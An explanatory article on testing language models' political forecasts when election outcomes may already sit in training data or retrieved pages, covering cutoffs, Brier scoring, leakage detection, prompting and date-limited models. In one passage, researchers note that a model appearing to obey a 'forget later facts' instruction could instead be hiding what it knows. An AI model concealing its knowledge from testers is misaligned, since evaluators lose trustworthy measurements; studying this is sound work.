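# Testing AI models on political questions whose answers are not in their training data

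## Political questions, training data and scoring

People now ask language models, which are computer programs that produce text, political questions such as who will win an election, what a tax change would do, or which party suits their views. Answers about past elections are easy to check, but the model may have read the results in its training data. A correct answer about the 2020 US presidential election could come from a good grasp of voters, parties and electoral rules, or from one of the many pages that name the winner, and the answer alone does not show which. Researchers therefore look for political questions whose answers the model cannot have read.

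### What a model has read, and up to when

Developers build a language model in two stages. In pretraining, software feeds the model an enormous body of text, has it guess each word from the words before it, and adjusts billions of internal numbers, called weights, to improve the guesses. Facts that recur in the text end up in the weights, though not as entries that anyone could look up or delete individually. In post-training, the developer uses further examples and feedback to turn the result into a usable assistant. Anthropic (2026), the US company that makes the Claude models, lists the training data for Claude Sonnet 5.5 as public internet text, public and private datasets, text generated by other models, and possibly material from users who allowed it. After training, the weights stay fixed. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) point out in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the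 Future* that, for the finished model, anything that happens after the last date in its training text is in the future.

A model's training cutoff is the date after which, according to its developer, its training text contains little or nothing. Anthropic's product page *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) gives a cutoff of June 2026 for that model, which was released on 1 September 2026. Anthropic's *Models overview* gives the same month for the newer Claude Fable 5.2. If the date is right, both models' training text included plenty of material on the US midterm campaign up to early summer 2026, but nothing about the results of the November elections.

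"Little or nothing" matters in that definition because a model may know a little about events after a published cutoff. Anthropic publishes two dates per model, the end of the training data and a "reliable knowledge cutoff" up to which the model's knowledge is most extensive. For Claude Fable 5.1 they coincide. For the older Claude Haiku 4.5, the reliable date is February 2025, while Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* puts the end of the data in July 2025. A tester who used the February date might ask about Canada's federal election of April 2025, which the training data may well cover.

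Some researchers test models' stated cutoffs. In *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) asked a range of models 1,713 questions about news events from 2021 to 2025 and looked for the dates at which the answers suddenly got worse. For Grok-4, from the company xAI, the drop came in late 2024, in line with xAI's stated cutoff of November 2024. When asked for its cutoff, the model gave November 2023. Claude Sonnet 4 showed two drops. Its average mark, out of 2, fell from 1.25 to 0.93 in February 2023 and to 0.05 in December 2024, so it had only patchy knowledge of the news for almost two years before its stated cutoff. GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model with downloadable weights, did markedly worse on events from September 2023 on, although its declared cutoff was July 2024. Models' own statements about their cutoffs are evidently unreliable, and a model may have only partial knowledge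 of a long period before the developer's stated date.

A stated cutoff can also be too early. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) tested a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o whose official cutoff was October 2023. It answered that it knew of no meeting that year between Presidents Biden and Xi. When the researchers told it that its cutoff was November 2023, it gave the correct date, 15 November. They concede that this may have been a lucky guess, since newspapers were discussing such a meeting in October. Karger, Bastani and colleagues (2025) warn in *ForecastBench*, the paper behind a live forecasting tournament, that post-training can also add later facts. Paleka and colleagues suggest leaving a margin of a few months after the stated cutoff, or using the model's release date instead, since a model can't have been trained on text written after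 its release.

### How an outcome reaches the model

The best-known way for a model to get the answers is from its training text. Contamination is the presence of a test's answers, or text that gives them away, in a model's training data, even if the test question itself does not appear there. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, describe the mechanism as a common cause, in which events after the forecast date both settle the question and generate a mass of new text that then goes into training. Elections are an extreme case. Once a country has voted, nearly everything people write about its politics presupposes the result, for example by mentioning whose budget it is, which party is choosing a new leader or who flew to the summit. Even if a developer removed every article announcing the winner, the model would probably still learn who won. Telling the model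 to ignore what it knows does not reliably help either because, according to *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026), a model can avoid mentioning later facts while its forecasts still benefit from them.

An outcome can also arrive through documents. Many forecasting systems search the web before they answer, and in a backtest, a test on settled events run as if the date were earlier, the tester has to keep that search in the past. Later information that gets through anyway is retrieval leakage. The usual safeguard is the search engine's own date filter, and it works badly. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, took 393 settled questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, set the filter to the day each question opened, and fetched about 100 pages per question. With Google, at least one page revealed the answer outright for 41%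 of the questions. With DuckDuckGo the figure was 55%. (A language model graded the pages. On a sample of 134 it gave the same grade as human readers 76% of the time, mostly missing by one step on the scale.)

Their examples show how hard such leaks are to filter. One question, from November 2021, was whether North Korea would launch another intercontinental missile before 2024. The search returned a missile database that went online in 2017 but that its editors had kept updating through 2023. It also returned a 2016 article with a "related articles" box about a launch in December 2023. For a question on NATO enlargement, a page that gave its last update as 2020 mentioned Finland's accession in 2023. A page can also leak an answer by what it omits. A CNN timeline of US–Iranian conflict that runs to 2025 and includes no war more or less answers the question of whether there would be one by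 2024. The ranking of results is a subtler problem. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "jan 6" with the filter set before 2020, results about US politics ranked near the top, although the date became associated with US politics only with the events at the Capitol in 2021.

Developers also supply their own documents to chat products, in the form of standing instructions that users normally do not see and that developers can revise after training ends. Willison (2026), a software developer's weblog, quotes a passage in which Anthropic tells Claude about US export controls that halted access to two of the company's models in June 2026, and adds that Claude knows of this only from the notice because it happened after the training cutoff. When a tester uses the public chat product instead of the bare model, the model also receives any news those instructions contain.

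Answers in a model's weights and answers in the documents it retrieves need different remedies. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that cleaning a dataset does not remove answers already in the weights. A frozen archive, a stored set of pages captured before a given date and not changed since, can stop retrieval leakage, but it does not remove answers from the weights either.

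The remaining way for an answer to leak is through the question's own wording, a problem testers tend to create themselves. To get enough material, Chandak and colleagues had one model write forecasting questions from news articles and another select the best. More than 40% of the selected questions contained the answer word for word, although the instructions forbade it. Rewriting or rejecting questions dealt with about 90% of these cases, and a simple text search caught the rest. Hints are harder to catch than verbatim answers. A sample question from the same project asks who will be confirmed as the new prime minister of Ukraine by 17 July 2025. The project's model could read only news published at least a month before that date, and a forecaster working from mid-June would learn from the words "new prime minister" that the incumbent was about to leave.

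A question's inclusion in a test set can reveal its answer, even if its wording does not. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a backtest run in 2025 that includes a question from 2021, "Will Queen Elizabeth live to be 100?" She would have turned 100 in 2026, so testers could know the answer in 2025 only if it was "no". Likewise, one published set contains only questions resolved by January 2024, so the answer to its question "Will Sudan experience a civil war before 2036?" must be "yes", because a "no" could not be confirmed until 2036. At least 3.8% of the questions in that set had this defect, as did at least 10% in another set. Testers can avoid the problem by keeping only questions for which every possible answer could have been verified by the time of the test. Questions about scheduled elections easily meet this condition, since the result is due on the same date whoever wins.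 Questions about resignations, coups and early elections often don't meet it when their deadlines are years away.

### Forecasts, policy effects and advice

The term "political question" covers tasks that need quite different tests. Forecasts of events, such as whether the incumbent will win, whether a bill will pass by June, or who will be the next prime minister, are the simplest to score. A good forecasting question comes with a resolution rule, a written rule for which event or source settles it, and how. The rule for the Ukrainian question specifies the parliament's official announcement as the source, fixes the date, and requires the person's full name. Once the date has passed, anyone can compare the forecast with the outcome.

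Predictions about a policy's effects can be only partly scored against outcomes. Suppose a model predicts that a higher minimum wage will reduce employment by 20,000 jobs. A year later the statistics office publishes an employment figure, but the policy's effect is the difference between that figure and what employment would have been without the increase, which nobody can observe. A conditional forecast, which gives the probability of one event if another happens, has the same problem. The forecast "if the bill passes, unemployment will exceed 5%" can be scored only if the bill passes, and then the forecast for what would happen without the bill can't be scored. Where an experiment or a careful study has estimated a policy's effect, a tester can compare the prediction with that estimate, though the estimate has errors of its own.

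Explanations and advice have no outcome to check them against. Andrew Hall, a Stanford political economist, gives two examples in Free Systems' *Building Political Superintelligence*. A member of Congress uses Claude to outline legislation. In Japan, AI models have steered left-wing voters to the Communist Party, apparently because the models had access to the party's website and very little from the established newspapers. No later event will show whether the outline was good or the voting advice sound, so testers have to write criteria and have people or other models grade the answers. Anthropic does this for political balance, with 1,350 pairs of requests that ask for the same thing from opposite sides. Another Claude model grades whether the two answers in a pair are similar in depth and quality. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 97.9% without added instructions. The score measures even treatment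 as judged by another Claude model, so two equally shallow answers could do well. Long forecasts are also hard to grade, and Chandak and colleagues left essay-length ones out of their work because it is unclear how to mark them.

Hall has made the best-known case for putting forecasting at the centre of such testing. Hall launched Free Systems, a research group on AI and politics that Gilson (2026), in *A 'Radical' Lab Races to Study AI's Impact on Democracy*, describes as working fast in order to inform AI companies and governments. In Free Systems' *Can AI Reason About Politics?*, published at the start of 2026, Hall argues that ordinary tests leak into training data, after which nobody can tell ability from memory. The answer to an unresolved political question cannot leak in this way, because the outcome does not exist yet. Prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out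 if a stated event happens, supply many such questions, with written rules and with prices that informed people have backed with money. A model that did well on them could not be reciting results, and would have to be working from something like an understanding of strategy, voter behaviour and institutions. Hall therefore calls geopolitical forecasting a "hard test case" and says that success at it would be strong evidence of political reasoning. The part of this argument that needs evidence is the step from ruling out memory to inferring understanding. Hall trades on such a market with a home-built AI agent, and discloses consulting income from Meta and from a16z crypto, an investment firm.

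### Scoring a forecast

Forecasters give probabilities, and a single outcome rarely proves a probability right or wrong. A candidate with a 30% chance wins fairly often. The usual measure is the Brier score, the average squared gap between stated probabilities and outcomes, where an outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. For $N$ questions with forecasts $f_i$ and outcomes $o_i$,

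$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(f_i - o_i)^2 .$$

Lower Brier scores are better, and zero is perfect. A forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens. Suppose a model forecasts a party's chances in three races, and the party wins only the first.

| Race | Forecast | Outcome | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | won (1) | 0.01 |
| B | 0.6 | lost (0) | 0.36 |
| C | 0.3 | lost (0) | 0.09 |

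The gaps add up to 0.46, and dividing by three gives a Brier score of 0.153. Race B accounts for more than three quarters of the total, which is a reason to distrust any score based on a handful of races.

Squaring the error gives forecasters a reason to report what they believe. If a forecaster believes that an event has probability $q$ but reports $f$, the score they should expect is $q(1-f)^2 + (1-q)f^2$, which rearranges to $(f-q)^2 + q(1-q)$. Only the first term depends on the report, and it is zero when $f = q$, so exaggerating in either direction makes the expected score worse. Plain accuracy, the share of races called correctly, doesn't provide this incentive, because forecasts of 51% and 99% count the same if the candidate wins.

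The second term, $q(1-q)$, explains why a Brier score means little by itself. It is the average score of a forecaster who knows only the base rate, meaning how often events of a given kind happen. This score is 0.25 for events that happen half the time and 0.0475 for events that happen 5% of the time, so even a forecaster who knows only the base rate will score well on a test full of unlikely coups and resignations. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a test with 50 even-odds questions and 50 rare-event questions. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly but knows only the base rate for the even-odds questions scores 0.125. A forecaster who knows only the base rate for the rare events but improves from 0.25 to 0.15 on the even-odds questions scores about 0.1, and ranks higher.

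Hence the need for a baseline, a simple or existing forecast that the model must beat to add anything. Skill is the share of the baseline's error that the model removes:

$$\text{skill} = 1 - \frac{\text{Brier of the model}}{\text{Brier of the baseline}} .$$

Against "always 50%", the model in the example has a skill of 1 − 0.153/0.25, or about 0.39. Zero would mean that the model did no better than the baseline, and a negative number would mean that it did worse. Skill can be positive against one baseline and negative against another. Suppose a prediction market had priced the same three races at 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2. The market's Brier score would be 0.08 and the model's skill against it about −0.92, so anyone with access to the prices would have done better to ignore the model. Disagreement with a good baseline may also reflect a mistake rather than insight. The bet that Hall's agent ranked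 highest was on the Republicans to win both houses of Congress in 2026, which it put at 52.9% against a market price of 20%. According to Free Systems, the agent's stated reason was that the elections had already taken place.

Calibration is a separate property that describes how closely stated probabilities match frequencies, so that events given 70% happen about 70% of the time. Testers check it by sorting forecasts into bins and comparing each bin's average forecast with what happened. Calibration matters to anyone who acts on the numbers, but it does not measure knowledge. Paleka and colleagues illustrate this with a conclave of 100 cardinals. A forecaster who gives each of them 1% is perfectly calibrated but gives no information about who is more likely to be elected. Another gives 10% to each of five front-runners, one of whom becomes pope, and 0.5% to everyone else. The second forecaster's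 calibration is worse, since one in five of the "10%" cardinals was elected. Yet the second forecast is better, and it has the better Brier score, 0.0085 against 0.0099.

The answers to political questions are often correlated, and no scoring formula removes this problem. In September 2024, many questions about American policy in 2025 depended on who would win the presidency. An honest forecaster had to average over both possibilities on each question, while one who treated either result as certain had roughly an even chance of an outstanding score on the whole set. In a ranking of dozens of models, the top one may simply have bet on the right result, so Paleka and colleagues recommend testing over several separate periods.

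Leaked outcomes greatly distort all of these numbers. El Lahib and colleagues gave GPT-OSS-120B 93 yes-or-no questions from 2025 for which the date-filtered search had found at least one page with the answer. When the model saw only clean pages, its Brier score was 0.242, hardly better than always saying 50%. When it saw the pages that leaked strongly, its score was 0.108, which raised the same model's skill from about 0.03 to 0.57.

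Even a partial memory of the outcome can improve a model's score. Zhang and Stadie model a leak as moving the forecast a fraction $w$ of the way from the model's honest forecast to the truth. The remaining error is $(1-w)$ times the honest error, and since the Brier score squares errors, the score is multiplied by $(1-w)^2$. A leak of $w = 0.5$ therefore gives 75% of the benefit of a full memory, and $w = 0.3$ gives 51%. In the three races above, a model with $w = 0.5$ would forecast 0.95, 0.3 and 0.15, none of which looks like a recited answer. Its Brier score would be 0.038 instead of 0.153, and its skill 0.85 instead of 0.39. The formula assumes that the leak moves the forecast toward the truth, which a garbled memory might not do. When the assumption holds, the gain is largest on questions where the honest forecast would have been badly wrong, which in elections are the upsets.

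## Experiments that show whether a model already knows the outcome

Memory of the outcome helps a model most on questions that a forecaster without it would get wrong, so those questions are good for detecting it. A model that keeps naming the winners of elections nobody could have predicted has probably seen the results. *Lookahead Bias in Pretrained Language Models* (Sarkar and Vafa, 2024) reports an experiment based on this idea, using elections to the US House of Representatives.

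### Elections too close to call

Sarkar and Vafa used Ballotpedia, an online encyclopedia of American politics, to get biographies of the two leading candidates in each contested House race from 2014 to 2022. They found both biographies for 732 races. They gave each pair to Llama 2 70B, a model from Meta, told it to use only information from before election day, and had it complete a sentence naming the more likely winner. Even in races decided by 0.5% to 2%, the model picked the winner 70–80% of the time.

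To see why that is suspicious, split the outcome $Y$ into two parts:

$$Y = \mu(X; I) + \varepsilon$$

$X$ is the text the model receives, $I$ is everything known before the vote, and $\mu$ is the best forecast anyone could make from the two. $\varepsilon$ is the part of the result that nobody could have foreseen. A forecast that uses only $X$ and $I$ cannot be correlated with $\varepsilon$, so Sarkar and Vafa define lookahead bias as a correlation between the forecast and $\varepsilon$. This is usually impossible to check, because nobody knows $\mu$. In a very close race, though, $\mu$ is about even for both candidates, and nearly all the variation in the result is $\varepsilon$. Political scientists often treat such races as coin tosses, and Sarkar and Vafa support this with a study, co-written by Hall, of more than 40,000 close races. A forecaster that uses only $X$ and $I$ should get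 about half of these races right.

If the races really were unpredictable, success on this test shows that later information reached the model. Failure is only weak evidence that none did, because a model may have lost the results of obscure races but retained those of famous ones.

It is less clear that the information came from the model's memory. Ballotpedia updates its pages, and a biography downloaded years later may mention that its subject took office in January 2019. Sarkar and Vafa do not describe restoring the biographies to their pre-election state. If lines like that stayed in, the biographies contained the answers, and the experiment is weaker evidence about the model's weights than it seems. The 2022 races could help settle this, because the version of Llama 2 they used has training text up to September 2022, two months before that election. High accuracy on those races, measured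 separately, would suggest that the answers came from the biographies.

Their other experiment doesn't have this weakness. They took 1,000 transcripts of companies' calls with investors from September to November 2019 and asked a chat version of the same model to predict each company's risks for 2020, using only information up to the call. "COVID-19" appeared in 6.8% of the answers, and it cannot have come from the transcripts because the term did not exist in 2019. The answers mentioned a pandemic or disease outbreak 8.0% of the time, against 2.2% when the researchers repeated the exercise with calls from 2018 and risks for 2019. Other traces are harder to spot, since a reader who saw only a warning about supply chains would take it for foresight. Adding "supply chain" to the search terms raised the figures to 26.6% for 2020 and 19.7% for 2019.

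### Asking for the fact directly

Near-ties and pandemics are rare, and testers usually want to know about other questions. In *The Memorization Problem*, Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025) asked OpenAI's GPT-4o, whose stated training cutoff was October 2023, for economic figures by name and date, without giving it any material to reason from. Election forecasts commonly use several of these series, such as unemployment and growth.

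| What the model had to supply | January 1990 to September 2023 | October 2023 to February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment rate, average error | 0.03 points | 0.26 points |
| Inflation, average error | 0.04 points | 0.38 points |
| GDP growth, average error | 0.15 points | 0.95 points |
| Daily close of the S&P 500 share index, average error | 0.61% | 16.87% |
| Month and year of a set of front-page headlines | 90.4% correct | 20.7% correct |

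For the last row, the researchers showed the model about nine headlines from one day's *Wall Street Journal* without the date. For days before the cutoff, it named the exact date 47% of the time.

The model remembered some figures much better than others. It reproduced the monthly change in US payrolls almost perfectly for the decade before the cutoff, but its average error since 1990 was 66%. For the same decade, its error on share prices was about 3% for the largest companies and 15% for the smallest. By the same logic, a model's memory of a presidential result should be much harder to keep out of a test than its memory of a state legislative one.

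A tester can check each question before using it to see whether the model already knows the outcome. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) describes a query that gives the model only a company's name and a date and asks what it recalls. The model will answer if its training data covers that day's events and should abstain otherwise. For an election, the query would contain only the constituency and the polling day.

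Recall checks can miss what a model knows, however, because a fact that one wording fails to bring up may surface with another. Lopez-Lira and colleagues therefore treat every positive result as a lower bound on what the model recalls. They also make a more general argument about tests on events before the cutoff. Suppose a tester asks a model to forecast the 2016 presidential election as of October 2016, and it gives Hillary Clinton an 85% chance. It may have based this on the polls, or it may have imitated forecasts published at the time, which are in its training data along with the result. A forecast favouring Donald Trump could likewise have come from good reasoning or from recall. Lopez-Lira and colleagues prove that, because both explanations fit any answer, no collection of such answers can establish what the same model would have said had its training stopped in October 2016. The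 proof covers only one model's answers taken alone, and comparing models with different cutoffs gives a tester more evidence.

### Accuracy on either side of the cutoff

If memory raises a model's accuracy, its accuracy should drop for events after its training cutoff. In *Are LLMs Prescient?*, Dai, Teehan and Ren (2025) built a test called Daily Oracle that can show such a drop. They used language models to turn daily news from 2020 to 2024 into forecasting questions, 16,783 of them yes-or-no questions and 14,727 with four options. The tested models then answered them without access to any documents.

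From the beginning of 2020 to the end of 2024, average accuracy across all the models fell from 64.68% to 50.74% on the yes-or-no questions, a relative decline of 21.55%, and from 58.30% to 51.69% on the multiple-choice ones, a relative decline of 11.33%. These declines cover the whole period, not just the drop at the cutoff. For the five models with known cutoffs, Dai and colleagues also give the average yearly change in accuracy before and after each model's cutoff.

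| Model and cutoff | Yes-or-no, before | Yes-or-no, after | Multiple choice, before | Multiple choice, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, April 2024 | −4.8% | −12.4% | −6.3% | −11.8% |
| GPT-4, April 2023 | −5.8% | −2.0% | −4.2% | −18.5% |
| GPT-3.5, September 2021 | −4.3% | −3.4% | +0.1% | −0.3% |
| Llama 3 8B, March 2023 | −2.0% | −6.5% | −2.2% | −1.3% |
| Gemma 2 2B, July 2024 | −1.4% | −3.7% | −4.5% | −4.1% |

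Accuracy declines more steeply after the cutoff in six of the ten comparisons, and in one of those six the difference is trivial. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's results fit the memory explanation well, while GPT-4's fit it on one type of question and contradict it on the other. One difficulty is that accuracy starts to fall long before the cutoff, probably because the training text covers recent events less than older ones. When Dai and colleagues gave models the article that contained the answer, accuracy rose to around 90% but still declined over the years for most models, so not knowing the outcomes cannot be the whole cause of the decline. Refusals also lower the scores because they count as errors. Mixtral 8x7B, which often declined to answer, scored 36% on the yes-or-no questions of 2024, well below chance.

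Later questions may also simply have been harder. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* controls for this by giving the same questions to two models with different training cutoffs. The questions came from Metaculus and were settled in the last quarter of 2024, which included the US presidential election. GPT-5.1, whose training text ends in September 2024, had a Brier score of 0.204. DeepSeek-V3.2, whose text runs to about the end of the year, did better, with a score of 0.136. On questions settled after both cutoffs, DeepSeek did slightly worse than GPT-5.1 (0.23 against 0.21), so *Simulated Ignorance Fails* attributes its lead in late 2024 to leaked knowledge. The comparison covers only one pair of models and one quarter, and some of DeepSeek's advantage may have come from campaign news rather than the outcomes themselves. However, both models had been told to use nothing from after 2022, which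 excluded that news as well.

### When a model remembers 30% of the answers

Suppose a test consists of 100 past political questions. A panel of people has a Brier score of 0.16 on them. The model's true score, the one it would get without any memory of the outcomes, is 0.20, so it is the weaker forecaster. But it remembers 30 of the outcomes and gives those a probability of exactly 1 or 0, which adds no error. Its measured score is

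$$0.30 \times 0 + 0.70 \times 0.20 = 0.14 .$$

The model now appears to beat the panel by 0.02, but it is actually worse by 0.04. In general, remembering a share $m$ of the outcomes multiplies a model's score by $1-m$. This model would match the panel at $m = 1 - 0.16/0.20$, or 20%.

If the tester could find and remove all the remembered questions, the model would get its true score. Suppose a recall check finds 20 of the 30. The model still remembers ten of the 80 questions left, and it scores $70 \times 0.20 / 80 = 0.175$. This is better than its true score of 0.20, but worse than the people's score. If the check finds only ten, 90 questions remain and the score is $14/90$, or about 0.156, so the model still appears to beat the people. These calculations assume that remembered questions are no harder or easier than the rest. Models tend to remember prominent events, so scores in real tests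 will be higher or lower than these.

A share of 30% is plausible. On later questions, DeepSeek's score was about a tenth worse than GPT-5.1's, so without leakage we would expect it to score roughly 0.22 on the questions from late 2024. It actually scored 0.136, which is what a model would get if it had memorized about 39% of the outcomes. This estimate is rough because it comes from rounded averages, and the real leak was probably a mixture of firm and vague memories.

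### Telling the model to forget

The simplest remedy is to tell the model in the prompt to ignore everything after a certain date. When Sarkar and Vafa instructed the model to consider only information up to the investor call, "COVID-19" appeared in 6.8% of the answers, compared with 12.2% without the instruction.

In *ExAnte*, Liu, Wei and colleagues (2026) measured how often models break such an instruction. They collected about 300 events from 2007 to 2022 that were hard to foresee, including disasters, sports results and elections. First they checked that a model knew the exact date of an event, because a model cannot leak what it does not know. Then they told it to assume the current date was a week, a month or a year before the event, and asked for the event's date again. They counted a correct answer as a leak. The table gives the share of leaks for the shortest and longest gaps.

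| Model | Only given the earlier date | Also told to use nothing later | Asked afterwards to check its answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, one week | 67.3% | 38.0% | 34.1% |
| GPT-4o, one year | 12.1% | 3.5% | 4.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one week | 60.3% | 26.7% | 2.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one year | 27.9% | 1.9% | 4.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, one week | 97.4% | 97.7% | 20.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, one year | 86.1% | 71.7% | 3.8% |

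Leaks were generally more common when the pretended date was close to the event. This is a problem for election tests, which often require a forecast a few days or weeks before the vote. Asking the model afterwards whether it had used later information, and having it redo the answer if so, usually worked best. All three models date from 2024, and newer ones may follow such instructions better. The questions are also odd as forecasting questions, since asking when a ship ran aground reveals that it did. In the sample question in *ExAnte*, the model must assume that the date is 28 January 2012 and say when the *Costa Concordia* ran aground, which had already happened on 13 January. A correct answer would not be a leak, and if the dataset contains many such errors, the leak rates are too high.

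Following the instruction can also make a model's predictions less accurate. In another part of *ExAnte*, the models had to predict share prices a year ahead. The explicit instruction cut GPT-4o's leaks from 87% to 7%, but the average difference between its predictions and those of human analysts rose from 72 dollars to 491. GPT-4o had largely stopped giving the true price and was giving implausible ones instead. The effect depends on the model, as Gemini's leaks fell from 36% to 6% with hardly any loss of accuracy.

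The instruction's place in the prompt also matters. Lopez-Lira and colleagues told GPT-4o to use nothing from after 2010 and asked it for the rate of US economic growth in each quarter. They counted an answer as right if it fell on the same side of 2.5% as the true rate. When the instruction was only in the system message, where developers put standing instructions, the model was right for 97.6% of quarters up to 2010 and 98.0% of those after it, so the pretended cutoff made no difference. When the user's message repeated the instruction, GPT-4o declined to answer for 38 of 51 later quarters and got 69% of the other 13 right. This could mean that the model obeyed, but Lopez-Lira and colleagues point out that a model hiding what it knows would produce the same pattern. They compare these results with the model's 40% accuracy after its real cutoff. That comparison is weak because it is based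 on six quarters, and for the same quarters the model was always right about whether growth had gone up or down.

Models have the most trouble forgetting a later fact when it affects the answer only indirectly. *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested prompts telling the model that its memory ends on a given 31 December and that it must assume it never learned anything later, however familiar it feels. The tests included 689 questions that never mention the event to be forgotten but whose answers depend on it. A political question of this kind would ask, as of 2015, whether the United States will still be committed to the Paris climate agreement in 2018. The question does not mention the 2016 election, but a model that knows the result has a large advantage.

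Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, tried to improve on these prompts by having the model restate its pretended cutoff in a short sentence, recall a relevant fact with its date, and then answer. On the indirect questions, this raised the share of answers that were correct for the pretended date from 51% to 66% for GPT-4o, its best result with any prompt, and from 39% to 59% for Llama 3.3 70B. Asking GPT-4o to think step by step cut its share to 25%, perhaps because the reasoning brought up later facts that the model then used.

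These tests examine only what the model writes, whereas *Simulated Ignorance Fails* compared Brier scores. Nine models answered questions settled before all their cutoffs and questions settled after them, and the paper measured leakage as the difference in scores. Telling the models to use only knowledge from before 2023 closed 48% of the gap. It closed 91% for business questions but only 33% for politics and geopolitics. According to the paper, the likely reason is that elections get so much coverage that their results become deeply embedded in the models.

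Checking the model's reasoning for mentions of later events does not help either. Three of the nine models were specially trained to reason at length. Under the instruction, 98.8% of their written reasoning did not mention later events, a slightly higher share than for the other six models, but their remaining gap was larger (0.097 against 0.067).

### Hiding names and dates

Another approach, called masking, removes names, dates and other identifying details from the question in the hope that the model will analyse the situation without recognising it. This can work only if the remaining details fit many cases, which is hard to achieve because real documents contain many clues to the case they describe.

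Sarkar and Vafa removed company names from 100 extracts of investor calls, and GPT-4 still named the company 70% of the time. When they also removed product names, it named 61%. When they removed years and months from calls, its guesses of the year correlated with the true year at 0.79. Lopez-Lira and colleagues also replaced numbers and places. GPT-4o still recognised every call by Apple, Meta and Microsoft, 66% of calls by large companies, and 31% of calls by small ones. Masking hid companies well only in very short texts. From a single masked headline, the model identified the largest companies 7.5% of the time, which is still five times the rate of random guessing.

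Political material is probably harder to mask without removing information a forecaster needs. Anyone who has read about the 2020 election would recognize it in a briefing about an unnamed president who seeks re-election during a pandemic, with record postal voting. The tester could delete the references to the pandemic and postal voting, but a forecaster would need both. Sarkar and Vafa make the same point with the phrase "slow and steady", which suggests different prospects for a manufacturer than for a technology firm. *Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Understand Chronology?* (2025) also lists damage to the text's meaning among the drawbacks of masking.

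Masking may still be useful. Lopez-Lira and colleagues cite a finding by Glasserman and Lin that, within the training period, a model predicted share prices better from headlines when company names were removed. The model's knowledge of the companies apparently distracted it more than its memory of the outcomes helped. Lopez-Lira and colleagues count a masked test as evidence of skill only if later knowledge would not change the model's answers and the answers are still better than a simple baseline. The first condition is hard to establish, because a model that fails to name the company may still recognise the year or the state of the economy.

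### Training only on text from before a date

Sarkar and Vafa recommend using models that were not trained on the later text. Economists have built several series of such models, mainly for testing investment strategies. *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models* (2025) introduced ChronoGPT, a series trained on dated text, and *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) added versions that can follow instructions. One of these was trained on no text written after 1999, so its training data doesn't include the results of any election since then.

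*DatedGPT* (Yan, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent series of twelve models with yearly cutoffs from 2013 to 2024. Each has 1.3 billion weights and was trained on about 100 billion words and word fragments, which took about 2,000 hours of computing on a specialised chip. Yan and colleagues sorted web pages by the date a crawler collected them, since a page collected in 2015 can't report what happened in 2016. Later information was harder to keep out of post-training, because the usual examples come from people or models with knowledge of the present. Yan and colleagues therefore had a current model write questions and answers from each year's documents, using only words from the source document and a list of connecting words.

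That rule keeps out later terms, but hindsight may still enter through the choice of documents, which a current model also made. Sarkar and Vafa warn that the selection of old text can itself leak information about later events. For example, a model trained on old financial news about only the companies that survived would be too optimistic about small firms. An archive limited to political parties that still exist would have the same fault.

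Researchers can use a series of models with successive training cutoffs to measure how much later knowledge helps, while holding the models' design and size constant. Yan and colleagues had their models judge whether 61,290 headlines from 2014 to 2024 were good or bad news for a company's shares. When they used the version from the year before each headline, a typical difference in judgment was associated with a difference of 0.283 percentage points in the next day's return. With the 2024 version, which had seen the later years, the difference in return was 0.330 percentage points. Not every study finds such a gain. *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models* reports only modest lookahead bias in a similar task, and *Does Training on Future Data Pay?* (2026) calls the evidence from financial language models mixed. Daily share prices are also a poor guide to politics, since far more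 people write about who won an election than about how a company's shares moved on one day.

Models with a clean cutoff are less capable. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues trained TypewriterLM only on texts from 1700 to 1913 (*A Language Model from 1913*, 2026). They compared it with Talkie, a larger model with a cutoff of 1930, and with Qwen3-4B, a small current model from China. The table shows accuracy on school science questions and on choosing a sensible continuation of a text. Guessing would give about 25% on both.

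| Model | Latest training text | Weights | Science questions | Continuations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.24 billion | 43.3% | 36.1% |
| Talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 55.8% | 49.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 2025 | 4 billion | 77.4% | 65.9% |

Some of the difference reflects unfamiliar language and subjects, since both tests are modern. That cannot explain the low score of the 2024 version of DatedGPT, which got 23.7% on MMLU, a four-option test of academic subjects that include US government and foreign policy. This is no better than guessing, so the model's failure to predict an election would be very weak evidence about what stronger models can do. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* accepts this limitation and offers its models as a conservative benchmark for the bias in others.

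Dated models need checking too, because later text can get into their training data. Luo and colleagues had to remove modern library stamps, catalogue numbers and web addresses from scanned books. They also report that Talkie correctly names the US president in 1936, six years after its cutoff. A broader check is to measure the probability a model assigns to descriptions of historical events. Luo and colleagues did this with 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025. The dated models assigned lower probabilities to descriptions of events after their cutoffs, while a modern Llama model assigned about the same probability to those from all periods. *Introducing talkie* reports a similar drop for Talkie, most pronounced for the 1950s and 1960s.

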